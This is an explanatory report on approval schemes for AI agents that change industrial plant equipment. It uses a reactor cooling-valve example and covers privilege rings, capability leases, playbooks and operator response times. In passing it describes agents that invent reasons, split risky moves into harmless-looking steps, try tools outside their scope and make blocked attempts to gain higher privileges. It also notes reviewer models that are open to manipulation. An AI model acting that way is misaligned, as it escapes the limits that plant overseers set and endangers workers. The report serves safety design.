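| Decision at 0.55 | Granted for 15 minutes | Denied for insufficient trust |

An attestation wouldn't change the denial, because the score would still be too low.

An engineer could label the move reversible, because the valve can return from 60 to 40 per cent in moments, or irreversible, because the batch may not recover from too much cooling. The engineer might compromise on "partly reversible", and the software would then grant the request as if the move were fully reversible. The right label may also depend on the stage of the recipe, which a label fixed in advance can't reflect.

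The decision would be the same if a contractor were working on the cooling-water line, if the gauge read 3 °C too high, or if the agent had invented its reason. None of the listed grounds for denial depends on whether the stated reason is true or on the state of the plant. The trust score helps little, since it reflects the agent's record and not the merits of this request. An agent with the same score could get the same permission when the reactor was at 40 °C and needed no cooling.

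The permission also covers more than the cooling valve. If engineers had also labelled the reactor's feed valve reversible, the agent could open it. Ring 2's default rate limit of 20 calls a second would allow about 18,000 valve commands in 15 minutes. A plant could limit the agent to one valve by adding what Microsoft calls capability guards, which are lists of the tools an agent may or may not use. It would also need a much lower rate limit.

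These gaps are in a specification for ordinary software, and software approval in general may not have them. Under Microsoft's rules, approval depends on the agent and the type of action, but a plant also needs criteria that account for the situation.

That situation includes what the agent has already done. Tallam points out that ordinary rule engines decide one request at a time, keep no memory of the session and answer only yes or no. An agent could get approval for a small cut in cooling and then a small increase in feed, each harmless alone but dangerous together. Engineers can program software to track earlier steps, as with Joo and Kim's limit on cumulative change.

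Tallam proposes that the software take the session into account when deciding, and that it have six responses beyond yes and no: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. For the reactor, narrowing could mean granting access to one valve for five minutes. Tallam has built and measured the core of the decision software but has not yet evaluated the full system with live agents.

### Capability leases

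*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a research group in Harbin, China, presents criteria that do check engineering facts. The agents in this work change design files. An agent might alter a part in computer-aided design (CAD) software, simulate the result and ask to make the new version official. The tests involve no live plant equipment, but the decision procedure would suit a plant better than Microsoft's.

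The group separates what an agent has shown it can do from what it may do now. An agent with a proven record in simulation still needs a capability lease, a temporary permission that grants only the authority its task requires. The lease applies to one agent and one task, and specifies the objects, operations, expiry time and conditions under which a human takes over. It also refers to a fixed snapshot of the facts and rules behind the decision.

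To decide whether to grant a lease, the software works through these steps:

1. It turns the request into a list of requirements, such as the object, the operation, the conditions that must already hold, the expected effect and the features that must stay unchanged.
2. It fixes the list of mandatory checks before running any of them.
3. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unknown. Confirmed violations form a set V, and mandatory facts that remain unknown form a set U.
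4. If V contains anything, the software refuses, whatever else is unknown.
5. If V is empty but U is not, it holds the request until the missing facts arrive.
6. If both sets are empty and every mandatory check has a proper basis, it grants the lease.

Without the last condition, software with no checks installed could approve every request, because it would find no violations and no unknowns. Holding a request is also different from refusing it. A held request can go ahead once a missing reading returns, but unrelated favorable results can't cancel a confirmed violation.

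The lease lapses if the task changes, the agent switches to a different object, the risk rises or someone withdraws approval. It also lapses when the record of the agent's capabilities changes, which may happen after an update to its model, prompts or tools. Repeated retries or an irreversible write can trigger a human takeover, after which the agent loses its write access.

In a plant, software could recheck the conditions every second while the permission lasted, whereas an operator who approved a request at 02:10 may be dealing with another alarm by 02:12. When the lease lapsed, the ordinary control loop could take over. Wang, Liu and colleagues note that a similar approach, called Simplex, pairs an unverified advanced controller with a trusted fallback and switches between them. A plant is more likely to have a single safe fallback than design work, which they say may not have one.

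### What 0 of 29 hazardous commits means

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the lease rules as part of a larger set of controls. They wrote 29 hazardous cases, covering faults such as wrong units, outdated simulation data and expired claims about an agent's abilities, and ran each case once on four versions of the controls. A hazardous commit occurs when the system accepts a dangerous change into the official design.

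| Version of the controls | Hazardous commits out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Trusts the tools' own reports of success | 29 |
| Adds version checks and protection against conflicting or repeated writes | 26 |
| Adds isolation of proposed changes and a version check before activation | 22 |
| Adds the engineering rules | 0 |

With the engineering rules, the system refused 22 cases for confirmed violations and held four because facts were missing. It sent back the other three because the official design or other reference facts had changed since the evaluation.

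The result of 0 out of 29 shows that the code did what its developers specified in cases they wrote themselves. The paper stresses that this result does not measure the detection rate for unseen faults or the probability of safety. The weaker versions lacked the relevant engineering checks by design, so the fall from 22 to 0 mainly shows that the added rules caught the faults they were written for.

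Despite this result, the system's true miss rate, the share of dangerous requests it lets through, may be above zero. Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample of dangerous requests, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of almost 10 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In a later set of 30 tasks, the system accepted a cooling plate with channels 2.4 mm wide instead of the required 1.6 mm, because nobody had installed a check for width. The full design would have held that request because it lacked a mandatory check, but the prototype didn't implement this safeguard in general.

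The group's tests with missing information are more useful for a plant. The researchers hid each of four mandatory facts at random and counted how often the system held a legitimate change. It held 5 per cent of legitimate changes when each fact had a 1 per cent chance of being missing, and 55.5 per cent when that chance was 20 per cent. The second figure is roughly the 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴) expected if the system holds every change with a missing fact. The system approved no hazardous changes at any level. When the researchers made it treat unknown facts as satisfied, it approved 48 of 200 hazardous changes at the 20 per cent level.

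Holding therefore prevented many bad approvals in this test, but it also delayed a lot of work. A design file can wait, but the reactor would keep warming during a hold. A plant that adopts the hold rule needs reliable, preferably duplicate, sources for the facts its criteria depend on, and a person who can take over when a request gets stuck.

In another experiment, stricter criteria did not reduce the number of tasks the agent completed. An LLM chose the actions while a test program simulated the tools. With the full controls, the agent completed 54 of 72 tasks, and all 64 actions that the rules classed as unsafe were blocked. With weaker controls that lacked the engineering rules, it completed 52 tasks and made 16 hazardous commits.

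One reason may be that the software told the agent what was wrong. In 16 further runs, the researchers forced a hold on the first turn. In 14 of them, the agent supplied the missing evidence and recovered within two turns. In the other two, the agent faced a problem it couldn't resolve alone, and the system passed the request to a human.

### Criteria for the cooling valve

The same approach could work for the reactor. The table uses the readings from the operator's approval screen, and the limits are illustrative.

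| Criterion | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task covers this reactor and valve | Yes | Satisfied |
| Control and trip sensors agree within 1 °C | 83.0 and 82.7 °C | Satisfied |
| Temperature is above 80 °C and rising | 83.0 °C, up 0.8 °C a minute | Satisfied |
| The agent will only open the valve, by 20 percentage points at most | 40 to 60 per cent | Satisfied |
| The 95 °C trip is active | Active | Satisfied |
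| Nobody has an open work permit on the cooling-water lines | Contractor until 06:00 | Violated |

The software refuses the request because the contractor's permit is still open. Under Microsoft's rules, the same request would have been approved with the valve move labelled reversible. If the permit database were offline, the last result would be unknown and the software would hold the request. If the contractor had finished and closed the permit, the software would grant the lease at once, then cancel it if the two sensors' readings drifted apart, someone moved the valve by hand or a new permit opened.

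The third criterion takes over part of the job of the agent's stated reason. The software doesn't need to believe that the reactor is heating up, because it can read the temperature itself. (Two gauges with the same calibration error would still mislead it.)

A refusal leaves the reactor warming, so the software should immediately alert the operator and name the criterion the request failed. A plant that automates every approval still needs someone to handle refused requests.

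### Fixed rules and reviewer models

All the criteria in the table are fixed rules. They give the same answer for the same readings, and engineers can test them at their limits, for instance with sensors that differ by 0.9 and then by 1.1 °C. A reviewer model instead reads the request, perhaps with the agent's recent history and some written guidance, and judges whether to allow it, as in the auto mode of the coding agent Claude Code.

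One way to tell a fixed rule from a reviewer model is to reword the agent's reason without changing any facts. A rule based on plant readings will give the same decision, but a reviewer model may give a different one.

This sensitivity to language helps with odd requests that nobody foresaw. A reviewer model might flag a request to open a valve from an agent assigned to write a maintenance report, even if no rule forbids it. But this sensitivity also exposes the model to the same manipulation as the agent. The model's decisions may also change when a supplier updates it, even if the plant's written guidance stays the same.

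Much of the case for software approval therefore applies only to fixed rules. A reviewer model doesn't tire and can work through the night. But engineers can't count on it to treat identical requests the same way, and past tests may be a poor guide to how it will respond to new wording.

Products can combine fixed rules with judgement. Microsoft describes its toolkit's policy engine as using both pattern matching and "semantic intent classification", which suggests a judgement about what an action is meant to achieve. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed policy kernel that makes the decisions and separate add-ons that detect threats or score risks. If an add-on uses a model, a wrong score can lead to a wrong decision even when the kernel applies its threshold correctly. A plant that buys a governance extension should therefore ask where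 every input to its rules comes from.

A cautious way to combine fixed rules with a reviewer model is to let the model refuse or escalate requests but never override a rule. The model could then refuse a request to open the valve if the agent's reason seemed strange, but no explanation from the agent could get the request approved while the contractor's permit was still open.

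## The case for dividing requests by risk, or never elevating agents

Under tiered approval, software decides low-risk requests and a person decides high-risk ones. A stricter alternative is never to elevate agents. An agent keeps its read access, and when the equipment needs a change, the agent asks for a playbook, a tested workflow that it cannot alter.

The main argument for dividing requests by risk is that reviewers have limited attention. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamp approvals, while sending none puts no limit on the agent's autonomy. A night operator who gets two requests can phone the contractor before answering, but one who gets sixty will probably skip the call.

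### Sorting by reversibility, reach, consequence and novelty

Most schemes start with reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, ties an agent's risk to its autonomy and to the scope and reversibility of its actions. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ExxonMobil applies the idea. The paper counts a coding agent's changes to a code repository as reversible, but not an agent's control commands to an industrial chemical process. By that standard, almost any write to the reactor is high-risk.

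Reach is the amount of equipment an action can affect. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) presents a system for cloud networks that estimates reach before every repair. It checks which services and customers would be affected if the repair failed, whether spare equipment could take over, and whether other work in progress could add to the damage. If the estimated reach is above a set threshold, the system blocks the action and alerts a person. At the reactor, the same check would have to include other vessels on the same cooling-water supply, since opening one valve can reduce the flow to the rest.

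Consequence is the harm a wrong decision could do, which at the reactor depends largely on whether the 95 °C trip is active.

Novelty matters because engineers set limits for familiar situations. Malik's system uses statistical methods to spot incidents that differ from known patterns, then involves a person. An international report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists IMDA's four triggers for human approval: "outlier behaviour", high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and user-defined boundaries. Even a small valve adjustment might therefore go to the operator for approval the first time the plant runs a new recipe.

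A request can be low-risk on one of the four properties and high-risk on another. Adding catalyst is routine in every batch, for example, but the catalyst can't be removed afterward. A cautious rule classifies each request by its riskiest property instead of averaging all four.

### Who does the sorting

Engineers usually write the sorting rule in advance, and software applies it to each request. AWS recommends combining fixed facts, such as the type of action and its target, with signals from the moment of the request, such as its frequency, the time of day and recent anomalies. Its baseline lets agents read without approval but requires one human reviewer for even a low-risk write, unless someone has given standing approval for that specific operation.

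ExxonMobil assesses whole agents rather than individual requests. Assessors first rate an agent's technical capabilities on a five-level scale, which sets an upper bound on its autonomy. They then use the company's risk process to choose how much autonomy to allow. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the application.

Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that the company gives less autonomy than their abilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out whole workflows alone, but it works under supervision because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers choose oilfield equipment. It may only advise, because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source and a sizing mistake can't be undone once the part is down the well. Sorting by agent is simple to administer,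 but it applies the same rule to an agent's most trivial and most dangerous requests.

People disagree about whether a good record should earn an agent more freedom. Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. In Malik's scheme, an agent moves up a level after sustained good results, measured partly by how often people override it, and drops back automatically if failures in one category of incident pass a threshold. A cloud network may have enough incidents to judge an agent this way. A reactor might have only a few serious upsets a year, so hundreds of successful small adjustments would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle one.

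### Three schemes compared

Kersting and Benndorf's PLC programming agent has four access levels, from advice to deployment, based on how close a step comes to the running machine. The agent never moves up a level by itself, so no software has to judge whether a deployment is low-risk. However, every deployment is at the same level, whether it changes the sequence of coloured discs on the demonstration plant or removes an interlock. Successful compilation doesn't show that a deployment is low-risk either, because, as Kersting and Benndorf note, checking whether the code does the right thing takes a test with real hardware or an expert's review.

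Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, describe a system for dispatchers at the mining company Eramet. It has three autonomy levels:

- suggestion, where the agent proposes and the dispatcher decides;
- approval, where the agent acts once the dispatcher has agreed;
- automatic, where the agent acts alone, but only within a limited set of reversible actions that people have authorised in advance.

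The company can set the autonomy level separately for each agent and each type of situation. This is more flexible than the PLC scheme, but it relies on someone choosing the right level. The design includes an independent layer of health and safety rules, but the prototype doesn't yet enforce them while running, so for now only the autonomy level determines whether dangerous actions go to a dispatcher. The prototype handled several dozen queries at an operating site between April and June 2026. The four that Guerin and colleagues describe in detail were requests for analysis of production data, so they don't show how well the automatic level works.

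Podala Narasimha's scheme for agents on Kubernetes, the software that runs the cloud clusters, takes into account both the action and where it happens, such as in staging (a test copy of the live system).

| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the change before it takes effect |
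| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to people | Human approval |
| Delete | Human approval | Human approval | Refused |

The "propose" row would work well in a plant, where an agent could prepare a complete new setpoint schedule overnight for an engineer to review in the morning. The columns are harder to copy because few plants have a spare reactor to test changes on. A simulator could serve as the development environment, but every real valve is in production, where a person must approve each change. A plant that copied this scheme directly would send nearly all of its agent's elevation requests to the operator.

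### Is the sorting rule an automated approval?

Critics of tiered approval can object that it only hides the automated decision. If the rule classes a dangerous request as low-risk, it has in effect approved the request without any person seeing it. Microsoft's privilege rings have this weakness, since an engineer's "partly reversible" label is enough to keep a request out of the stricter ring.

Rules for sorting requests by risk can also contain programming mistakes. Podala Narasimha's table lets agents make changes automatically in development, but the paper's sample policy, which is only illustrative, has a rule for restarting applications in production and none for restarting them elsewhere. The policy would therefore refuse a restart in development that the table allows. This mistake is a safe one, but a similar gap in a policy that allowed actions by default could let a production restart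 through without approval.

AWS accepts that software has to sort the requests, but it wants fixed rules to make the final decision because malicious text could manipulate an LLM. AWS also acknowledges that with a standing approval, a person exercises judgement when granting it rather than when the agent acts. It wants each approval limited to a specific command, set of values or resource, and rejects blanket approval for a whole type of operation.

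This reply deals with manipulation but not with badly chosen limits. A better defence is that sorting requests is easier than approving them. Software that approves the valve request must establish that more cooling is safe now, whereas software that only sorts it can send anything doubtful to the operator. An unnecessary referral takes time but does not damage the equipment. The objection is therefore strongest when the low-risk tier is wide. AWS advises organisations to adjust their thresholds if reviewers show signs of fatigue, and the easiest adjustment is to widen that tier so that software approves more.

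### The reactor request under tiered approval

A plant might sort the reactor agent's possible requests as follows. The limits are illustrative.

| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the temperature trend | No decision needed; the agent already has this right |
| Open the cooling valve by up to 5 percentage points in any 30 minutes, with all criteria satisfied | Software |
| Open the cooling valve from 40 to 60 per cent | Operator |
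| Move the cooling valve while someone has an open permit on the cooling-water lines | Operator |
| Bypass the 95 °C trip | Refused; people follow the bypass procedure |

The 30-minute limit works like Joo and Kim's limit on cumulative change and stops the agent from splitting one large move into four small ones.

If no contractor were at work, software could let the agent open the valve to 45 per cent immediately while the operator considered the rest of the request. This might slow the temperature rise and give the operator more time. Because the contractor's permit is open, the operator must decide on even this small move. The fully automated criteria led to a refusal here, but under the tiered rule the operator can phone the contractor and choose another remedy, still with 15 minutes at most to do so.

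### The Microsoft deployment

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that never elevates its agents. The system manages network equipment across hundreds of a cloud provider's data centres, and all six authors work at Microsoft. They reject giving agents the same rights as the people they serve, but also think that confining agents to a read-only sandbox wastes much of the agents' value.

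One approach is to separate diagnosis from repair. Agents can read data from the core platform and network devices but can't write to either, and they can't connect to a device directly. They can write to some monitoring and office systems, subject to the rules for each tool. When an agent finds a fault, it hands the repair to a playbook, a workflow that engineers have already written, reviewed and tested, and that runs the same steps in the same order each time. The playbook can hold limited write permissions that the agent can never obtain.

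The system has three tiers of authority:

- Standard access has no time limit and covers reading and diagnostics. Agents have this access.
- Elevated access lasts up to eight hours and covers configuration changes. Agents can reach it only through a playbook.
- Multi-party approval covers a single write to production and needs more than one person's consent. Agents can't even start the process.

Malik and colleagues justify the last restriction by arguing that a system with unpredictable behaviour should never be able to authorise its own high-risk operations, however good its record. The rule also stops an agent from wearing approvers down with repeated requests for production writes.

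### Five permission layers and a compound identity

Each time an agent calls a tool, software checks its permission at five layers, any of which can refuse the call. The last column gives a possible equivalent for the reactor.

| Layer | Example in the cloud network | Equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The caller belongs to the required security group | The agent is registered for this site |
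| Tool | It may use the network-map service but not the service that reaches devices | It may use the data archive but not the PLC gateway |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not update its configuration | It may read the valve's position but not change it |
| Parameter | It may not name an environment that begins with "prod" | It may name reactor 2 only |
| Execution context | It may act only during an active incident, on at most 10 devices | It may act only during an active alarm, on one reactor |

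The parameter layer blocked the most calls. Malik and colleagues found that controlling functions alone wasn't enough, because an agent permitted to query devices could map the whole network. The agents also regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, as Joo and Kim's agents did with setpoints.

The software needs to know on whose behalf the agent is acting, so every operation carries a compound identity. This combines a token from the person who delegated the task, the agent's own identity, and the context, such as the incident and the time limits. The agent gets only the rights that all three allow:

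effective rights = person's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ rights allowed in this context

Suppose the night operator is allowed to read data and move valves on reactors 1 to 4, the agent is allowed only to read their data, and the current alarm concerns reactor 2. The agent can then read data from reactor 2 and do nothing else. It doesn't gain the operator's right to move valves, and someone without access to reactor 2 couldn't get that reactor's data by asking the agent.

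The team that owns each tool writes the tool's permission rules in a shared repository, where another person has to review every change. Central staff managed the rules for the first three months, and after the tool teams took over, the median time to change a rule fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. A plant might not want permission changes that affect control equipment to go through that quickly.

### Eight months of results

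The deployment had more than 20 agents, more than 60 playbooks and 123 active human users. Playbooks ran 1,474 times in the measurement period. Malik and colleagues report these results over eight months:

- no unauthorised writes;
- 47 detected attempts to gain higher privileges, all of them blocked;
- a false denial rate of 0.3 per cent, meaning legitimate operations that the system refused;
- an average of 3.2 milliseconds for each permission check.

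The absence of unauthorised writes is good evidence that the barrier held. It doesn't show that the agents chose the right repairs, because a playbook that ran at the wrong time would still count as authorised. The 47 attempts are only those the system detected, so the count excludes any that got past it. The false denial rate seems tolerable. If it applies to all 450 daily agent operations in the results, the system wrongly refused one or two a day. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of thousands of operations a day without explaining the difference.) The paper doesn't compare the system with one in which agents request elevation, so the results can't show which is safer.

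Malik's companion paper reports that the incident system resolved over 90 per cent of well-understood faults without human help and took unnecessary action in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, none of which visibly affected customers. But the paper also describes agents that gain authority as they succeed, until they can refine their own procedures. The two accounts are compatible if trust only lets an agent start more playbooks without asking, but an agent that can rewrite its procedures no longer relies on playbooks it cannot alter.

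Malik and colleagues acknowledge four limitations. The person who delegates a task must have an active session, which makes it harder for agents to handle incidents after hours. The parameter rules match patterns in text and can't express every condition that depends on meaning. The system doesn't fully address the risk of one agent relying on another's output. It also depends on every tool team knowing enough about security to write sound rules.

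### What changes in a factory

This evidence comes from a cloud network, where one device can often take over from another and software can restore a saved configuration. A plant may have only one reactor, and restoring a saved configuration won't recover an overcooled batch. A plant whose older controllers don't check who sent a command would have to enforce the read-only rule in the network around them. A shared control-room login would also weaken the compound identity, because the system couldn't tell which operator had delegated the task.

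Chemical plants have a similar scheme. NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, recommends giving outside software read-only access to plant data. Its recommendation NE 178 describes how such software can request a change. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists the steps a request must pass, from authentication to a final check of the command it would produce.

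*Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* (Pakala and Diedrich, 2024) describes a prototype for a water tank. The outside software can send only two kinds of request, to open or to close the inlet valve. One server checks the sender and interprets the request. A second finds the matching control variable and reads the tank's level. If the level is below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum, the server rejects requests to close the valve. The outside software receives the outcome but never gets access to the valve.

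NAMUR designed the scheme for monitoring and optimisation software in general, and an industrial agent could use it too. But the scheme doesn't guarantee human approval. According to Pakala and Diedrich, under NE 178 plants should automate the decision to accept a request as far as they can. So even if an agent never gets elevated rights, the plant still has to choose whether a person or software decides when a playbook runs.

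### The playbook the reactor would need

Without elevation, the agent can only ask for a playbook that engineers have already written, not for access to the cooling valve. In Malik's system, software first records how engineers resolve incidents and looks for patterns across similar cases. It turns those patterns into steps with explicit starting conditions and checks, then tests the result against historical data. A plant could begin the same way with its operators' past responses to rising temperatures, but engineers would also need to test the playbook on a simulator and approve every later change.

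A playbook for extra cooling might contain these steps, again with illustrative limits:

1. Check the same plant conditions as the automated criteria (sensors, temperature, trip and work permits), and also that the recipe is at a stage where more cooling is safe.
2. Open the valve by 10 percentage points and confirm its new position.
3. Wait two minutes. If the temperature is still rising by more than 0.2 °C a minute, open the valve by another 10 points, up to a maximum of 60 per cent.
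4. If the valve doesn't move, the sensors disagree or the temperature falls below 80 °C, stop and alert the operator.
5. Once the temperature has been steady for ten minutes, return the valve to the ordinary control loop and record the result.

If the first opening had no effect, the reactor would be at 84.6 °C after two minutes and, at the same rate, would trip 13 minutes later. That night, however, the contractor's permit would stop the playbook at the first step, and the operator would have to take over.

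The agent chooses only which playbook to request and when. An attacker who controlled the agent could request extra cooling at a bad moment, but could not skip the checks or open the valve to 100 per cent. Engineers would still need to limit how often the playbook could run, and they would share responsibility for what it did.

Once this playbook exists, the ordinary control system could start it without an agent. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider solutions other than agents for repetitive tasks, since those solutions may carry less risk. An agent is more useful when the diagnosis is difficult, for example when the heat could come from a blocked cooling jacket or from feed entering too fast, and each cause needs a different playbook.

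Some faults will have no playbook. If slowing the feed is the best remedy for a stuck cooling valve but no playbook covers it, the agent can only tell the operator what it has found. ExxonMobil accepts the same restriction for its oilfield agent, which leaves every action to the engineers.

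## How long approval takes and what happens when nobody answers

When software refuses a request, holds it or classes it as high-risk, the operator has to decide, and the reactor keeps warming in the meantime. Whether this delay matters depends on how long the operator takes to answer and how long the process can go without a decision.

A human answer has four stages. The operator first notices the request, which takes seconds at the desk and much longer during a round of the plant. The request then waits while the operator deals with whatever arrived before it. Next, the operator reviews the request, for example by comparing two sensor readings or phoning the contractor. Finally, the operator replies, and the gateway checks the approval and sends the command. Only the review improves the decision, so a plant can shorten the other three stages without making approval less careful.

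Automated checks take almost no time. Malik and colleagues report that permission checks in the Microsoft cloud deployment averaged 3.2 milliseconds and that 99 per cent finished within 8.1 milliseconds. A five-minute human decision takes about 94,000 times as long as the average check. This comparison slightly favours software, because those checks only tested requests against stored rules. In a plant, the software would also have to read sensors and query the permit database, and some requests would still go to a person. But even if each check took ten seconds, nearly all of the reactor's 15 minutes would remain.

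### Process safety time

Engineers call the time a process can wait its process safety time. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, take the definition from the safety standard IEC 61511. The clock starts when something fails in the process or its ordinary controls, and it stops when the hazardous event would occur if the safety function did nothing. Their first estimate is a simple division:

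process safety time = (value at the hazard − value at the alarm) ÷ rate of change

For the reactor, (95 − 83) ÷ 0.8 gives 15 minutes. This is the time to the trip, and the hazard lies somewhere above 95 °C. The formula counts from the alarm, but the standard counts from the failure, so part of the process safety time has already passed when the agent files its request. The formula also assumes that the temperature rises at a constant rate, so Akintoye and Harrow check their estimates against a simulation of the plant.

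In January 2025, a member of the IEC 61511 committee said on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) that the definition was only partly helpful for deciding how fast equipment must respond, and that the committee was adding a new term, maximum equipment response time.

An approval in the fifteenth minute is too late, because the valve still has to move and the extra water still has to cool the vessel. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) cites a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time, though he questions the basis for it. Applied loosely to the reactor, this rule would leave seven and a half minutes to complete the approval and move the valve.

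Some real reactors have allowed little more time than that. On 19 December 2007, an operator at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, had a colleague phone the company's owners to report a cooling problem and ask them to return to the site. The call came at 1:23 pm, according to the chemical engineers' institute AIChE. One owner went to the control room to help, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst. The explosion killed four employees. The US Chemical Safety Board, CSB (2009), traced it to a runaway reaction that probably resulted from an inadequate cooling system.

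T2 had no AI agent, and the ten minutes are counted from the phone call, not from the start of the fault. Still, the accident shows how little time may remain after a call for help. It is weaker evidence for automated approval, because the investigators concluded that T2 hadn't recognised all the hazards of its process, so it could hardly have written the right approval criteria.

### The queue at the reactor

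Suppose one operator takes five minutes on average to review and answer a request, which is a rate of 12 an hour. The standard formula for a queue with a single server gives the mean time T from request to decision, and the share of requests that take longer than a time t:

T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

P(longer than t) = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

Here μ is the number of requests the operator can answer in an hour and λ is the number that arrive in an hour. If the operator can answer 12 and six arrive, T is 1 ÷ (12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes, and 22 per cent of requests (e^(−1.5)) take longer than 15 minutes.

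| Requests an hour | Operator's time spent on requests | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that take over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 6 minutes | 8% |
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 78% |

At ten requests an hour, the operator has ten minutes free in every hour, yet the mean wait is half an hour. Requests arrive unevenly, so several sometimes come together, and an operator who is already busy 83 per cent of the time is slow to clear the backlog. At 12 an hour, the backlog never settles at a stable level. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the general condition that AI decisions sent for human review must arrive more slowly than all the reviewers together can handle them.

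The formula rests on several assumptions:

- requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate;
- review times vary widely, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
- the operator sees each request immediately and takes requests in order of arrival;
- the operator has nothing else to do;
- no request expires while it waits.

Two of these assumptions make the estimated delay longer than it need be. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean delay at ten requests an hour would fall from 30 minutes to 17.5. If instead the operator could see which request was urgent and take it next, a rare urgent request would take about nine minutes on average, because it would wait only for the review in progress.

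The other assumptions make the operator's response times look better than they would be in practice. If noticing a request takes two minutes, for example, the share of decisions that miss the 15-minute limit at six requests an hour rises from 22 to 27 per cent. The assumption that the operator has nothing else to do is much less realistic.

### Alarms compete for the same operator

Control rooms have benchmarks for how many interruptions an operator can handle. The main sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users, and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for normal operation. The goal is about one alarm every ten minutes per operator console, while two is sub-optimal and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess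 the situation, correct it and see the reading recover before dealing with the next alarm.

Taken literally, a target of six alarms an hour at ten minutes each leaves an operator no time for an agent's requests. In practice, the operator spends part of each ten minutes watching a reading recover and can review a request meanwhile. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering puts the maximum manageable long-term average at 12 alarms an hour, and adds that such targets are based largely on the experience of companies on the committees. If a request takes about as much attention as an alarm, six of each in an hour would bring the operator to that maximum, and ten requests with six alarms would exceed it.

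Many control rooms have had no spare capacity for approval requests. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reported on 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the target of one alarm per ten minutes, and another quarter had one to two. Roughly four in ten were above the manageable range, even without requests from AI agents. The figures are more than 20 years old, so a plant should count its own alarms before deciding how many requests its operators can handle.

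Averages also don't show how bad the worst hours are. The IChemE guidance defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note on human performance in the oil and gas industry, the plant's operators had routinely ignored alarms that came at 300 to 400 a day, and one incident there produced 8,500. An agent monitoring the same sensors would probably file most of its requests during such an upset, when the operator has the least time to read them. Estimates that assume requests arrive at a steady rate are therefore unreliable when delay is most dangerous.

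### How much an operator's answer counts for

Safety engineers already limit how far a plant may rely on a person to respond in time. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* covers alarms that protect against major accidents only if an operator acts on them. The alarm and response count as a low-integrity function if the plant claims they reduce the risk by a factor of up to 10. Above that, the operator becomes part of a safety instrumented system and IEC 61511 applies. This limit matches the one-in-ten chance of failure that designers typically assume for an operator.

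When a larger risk reduction is claimed for an alarm, HSE repeats EEMUA's advice that the response should follow a written procedure that is "simple, obvious and invariant". A request for elevated permissions can't meet that condition, because the operator has to decide whether to approve it and the right answer changes with the state of the plant.

The time available to respond limits the credit further. Akintoye and Harrow cite the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, which gives operators a minimum of about 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. EEMUA has since revised the guide, most recently in *Alarm Systems* (2024). They applied the 2007 minimum to a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. In three simulated faults, a compressor overheated, the column's pressure rose and its liquid level fell. All three left operators with much less time than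 the minimum, so the alarms could not count as independent protection.

The reactor also has less time than this guidance requires, with only 15 minutes until the trip. A safety analysis that followed the guidance would not count on the operator to approve more cooling in time, and would rely on the trip instead. The plant can still let the operator decide, but only to save the batch.

### An attack that takes two and a half minutes

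Cyberattacks can leave even less time. Existing security guidelines rely largely on human operators to respond to intrusions, according to *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026). Le and Stadler trained an agent to respond without an operator.

One study used a software replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. An attacker already in the office network needs five steps to reach a tank: scan the network, scan a computer, break into it, inspect it for ways to control the PLCs, and tamper with the tank. Each step takes 30 seconds, so the fastest attack takes two and a half minutes. The defending agent can't see the attacker. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic and chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process or reset everything. Against three kinds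 of attacker, the best version of the agent performed nearly as well as one that could see the true state of the network.

If review times follow the distribution assumed in the queueing model, an operator who takes five minutes on average to review a request would finish within two and a half minutes in only 39 per cent of cases. This figure also assumes that the operator has no other work and that the request arrives the moment the attack begins.

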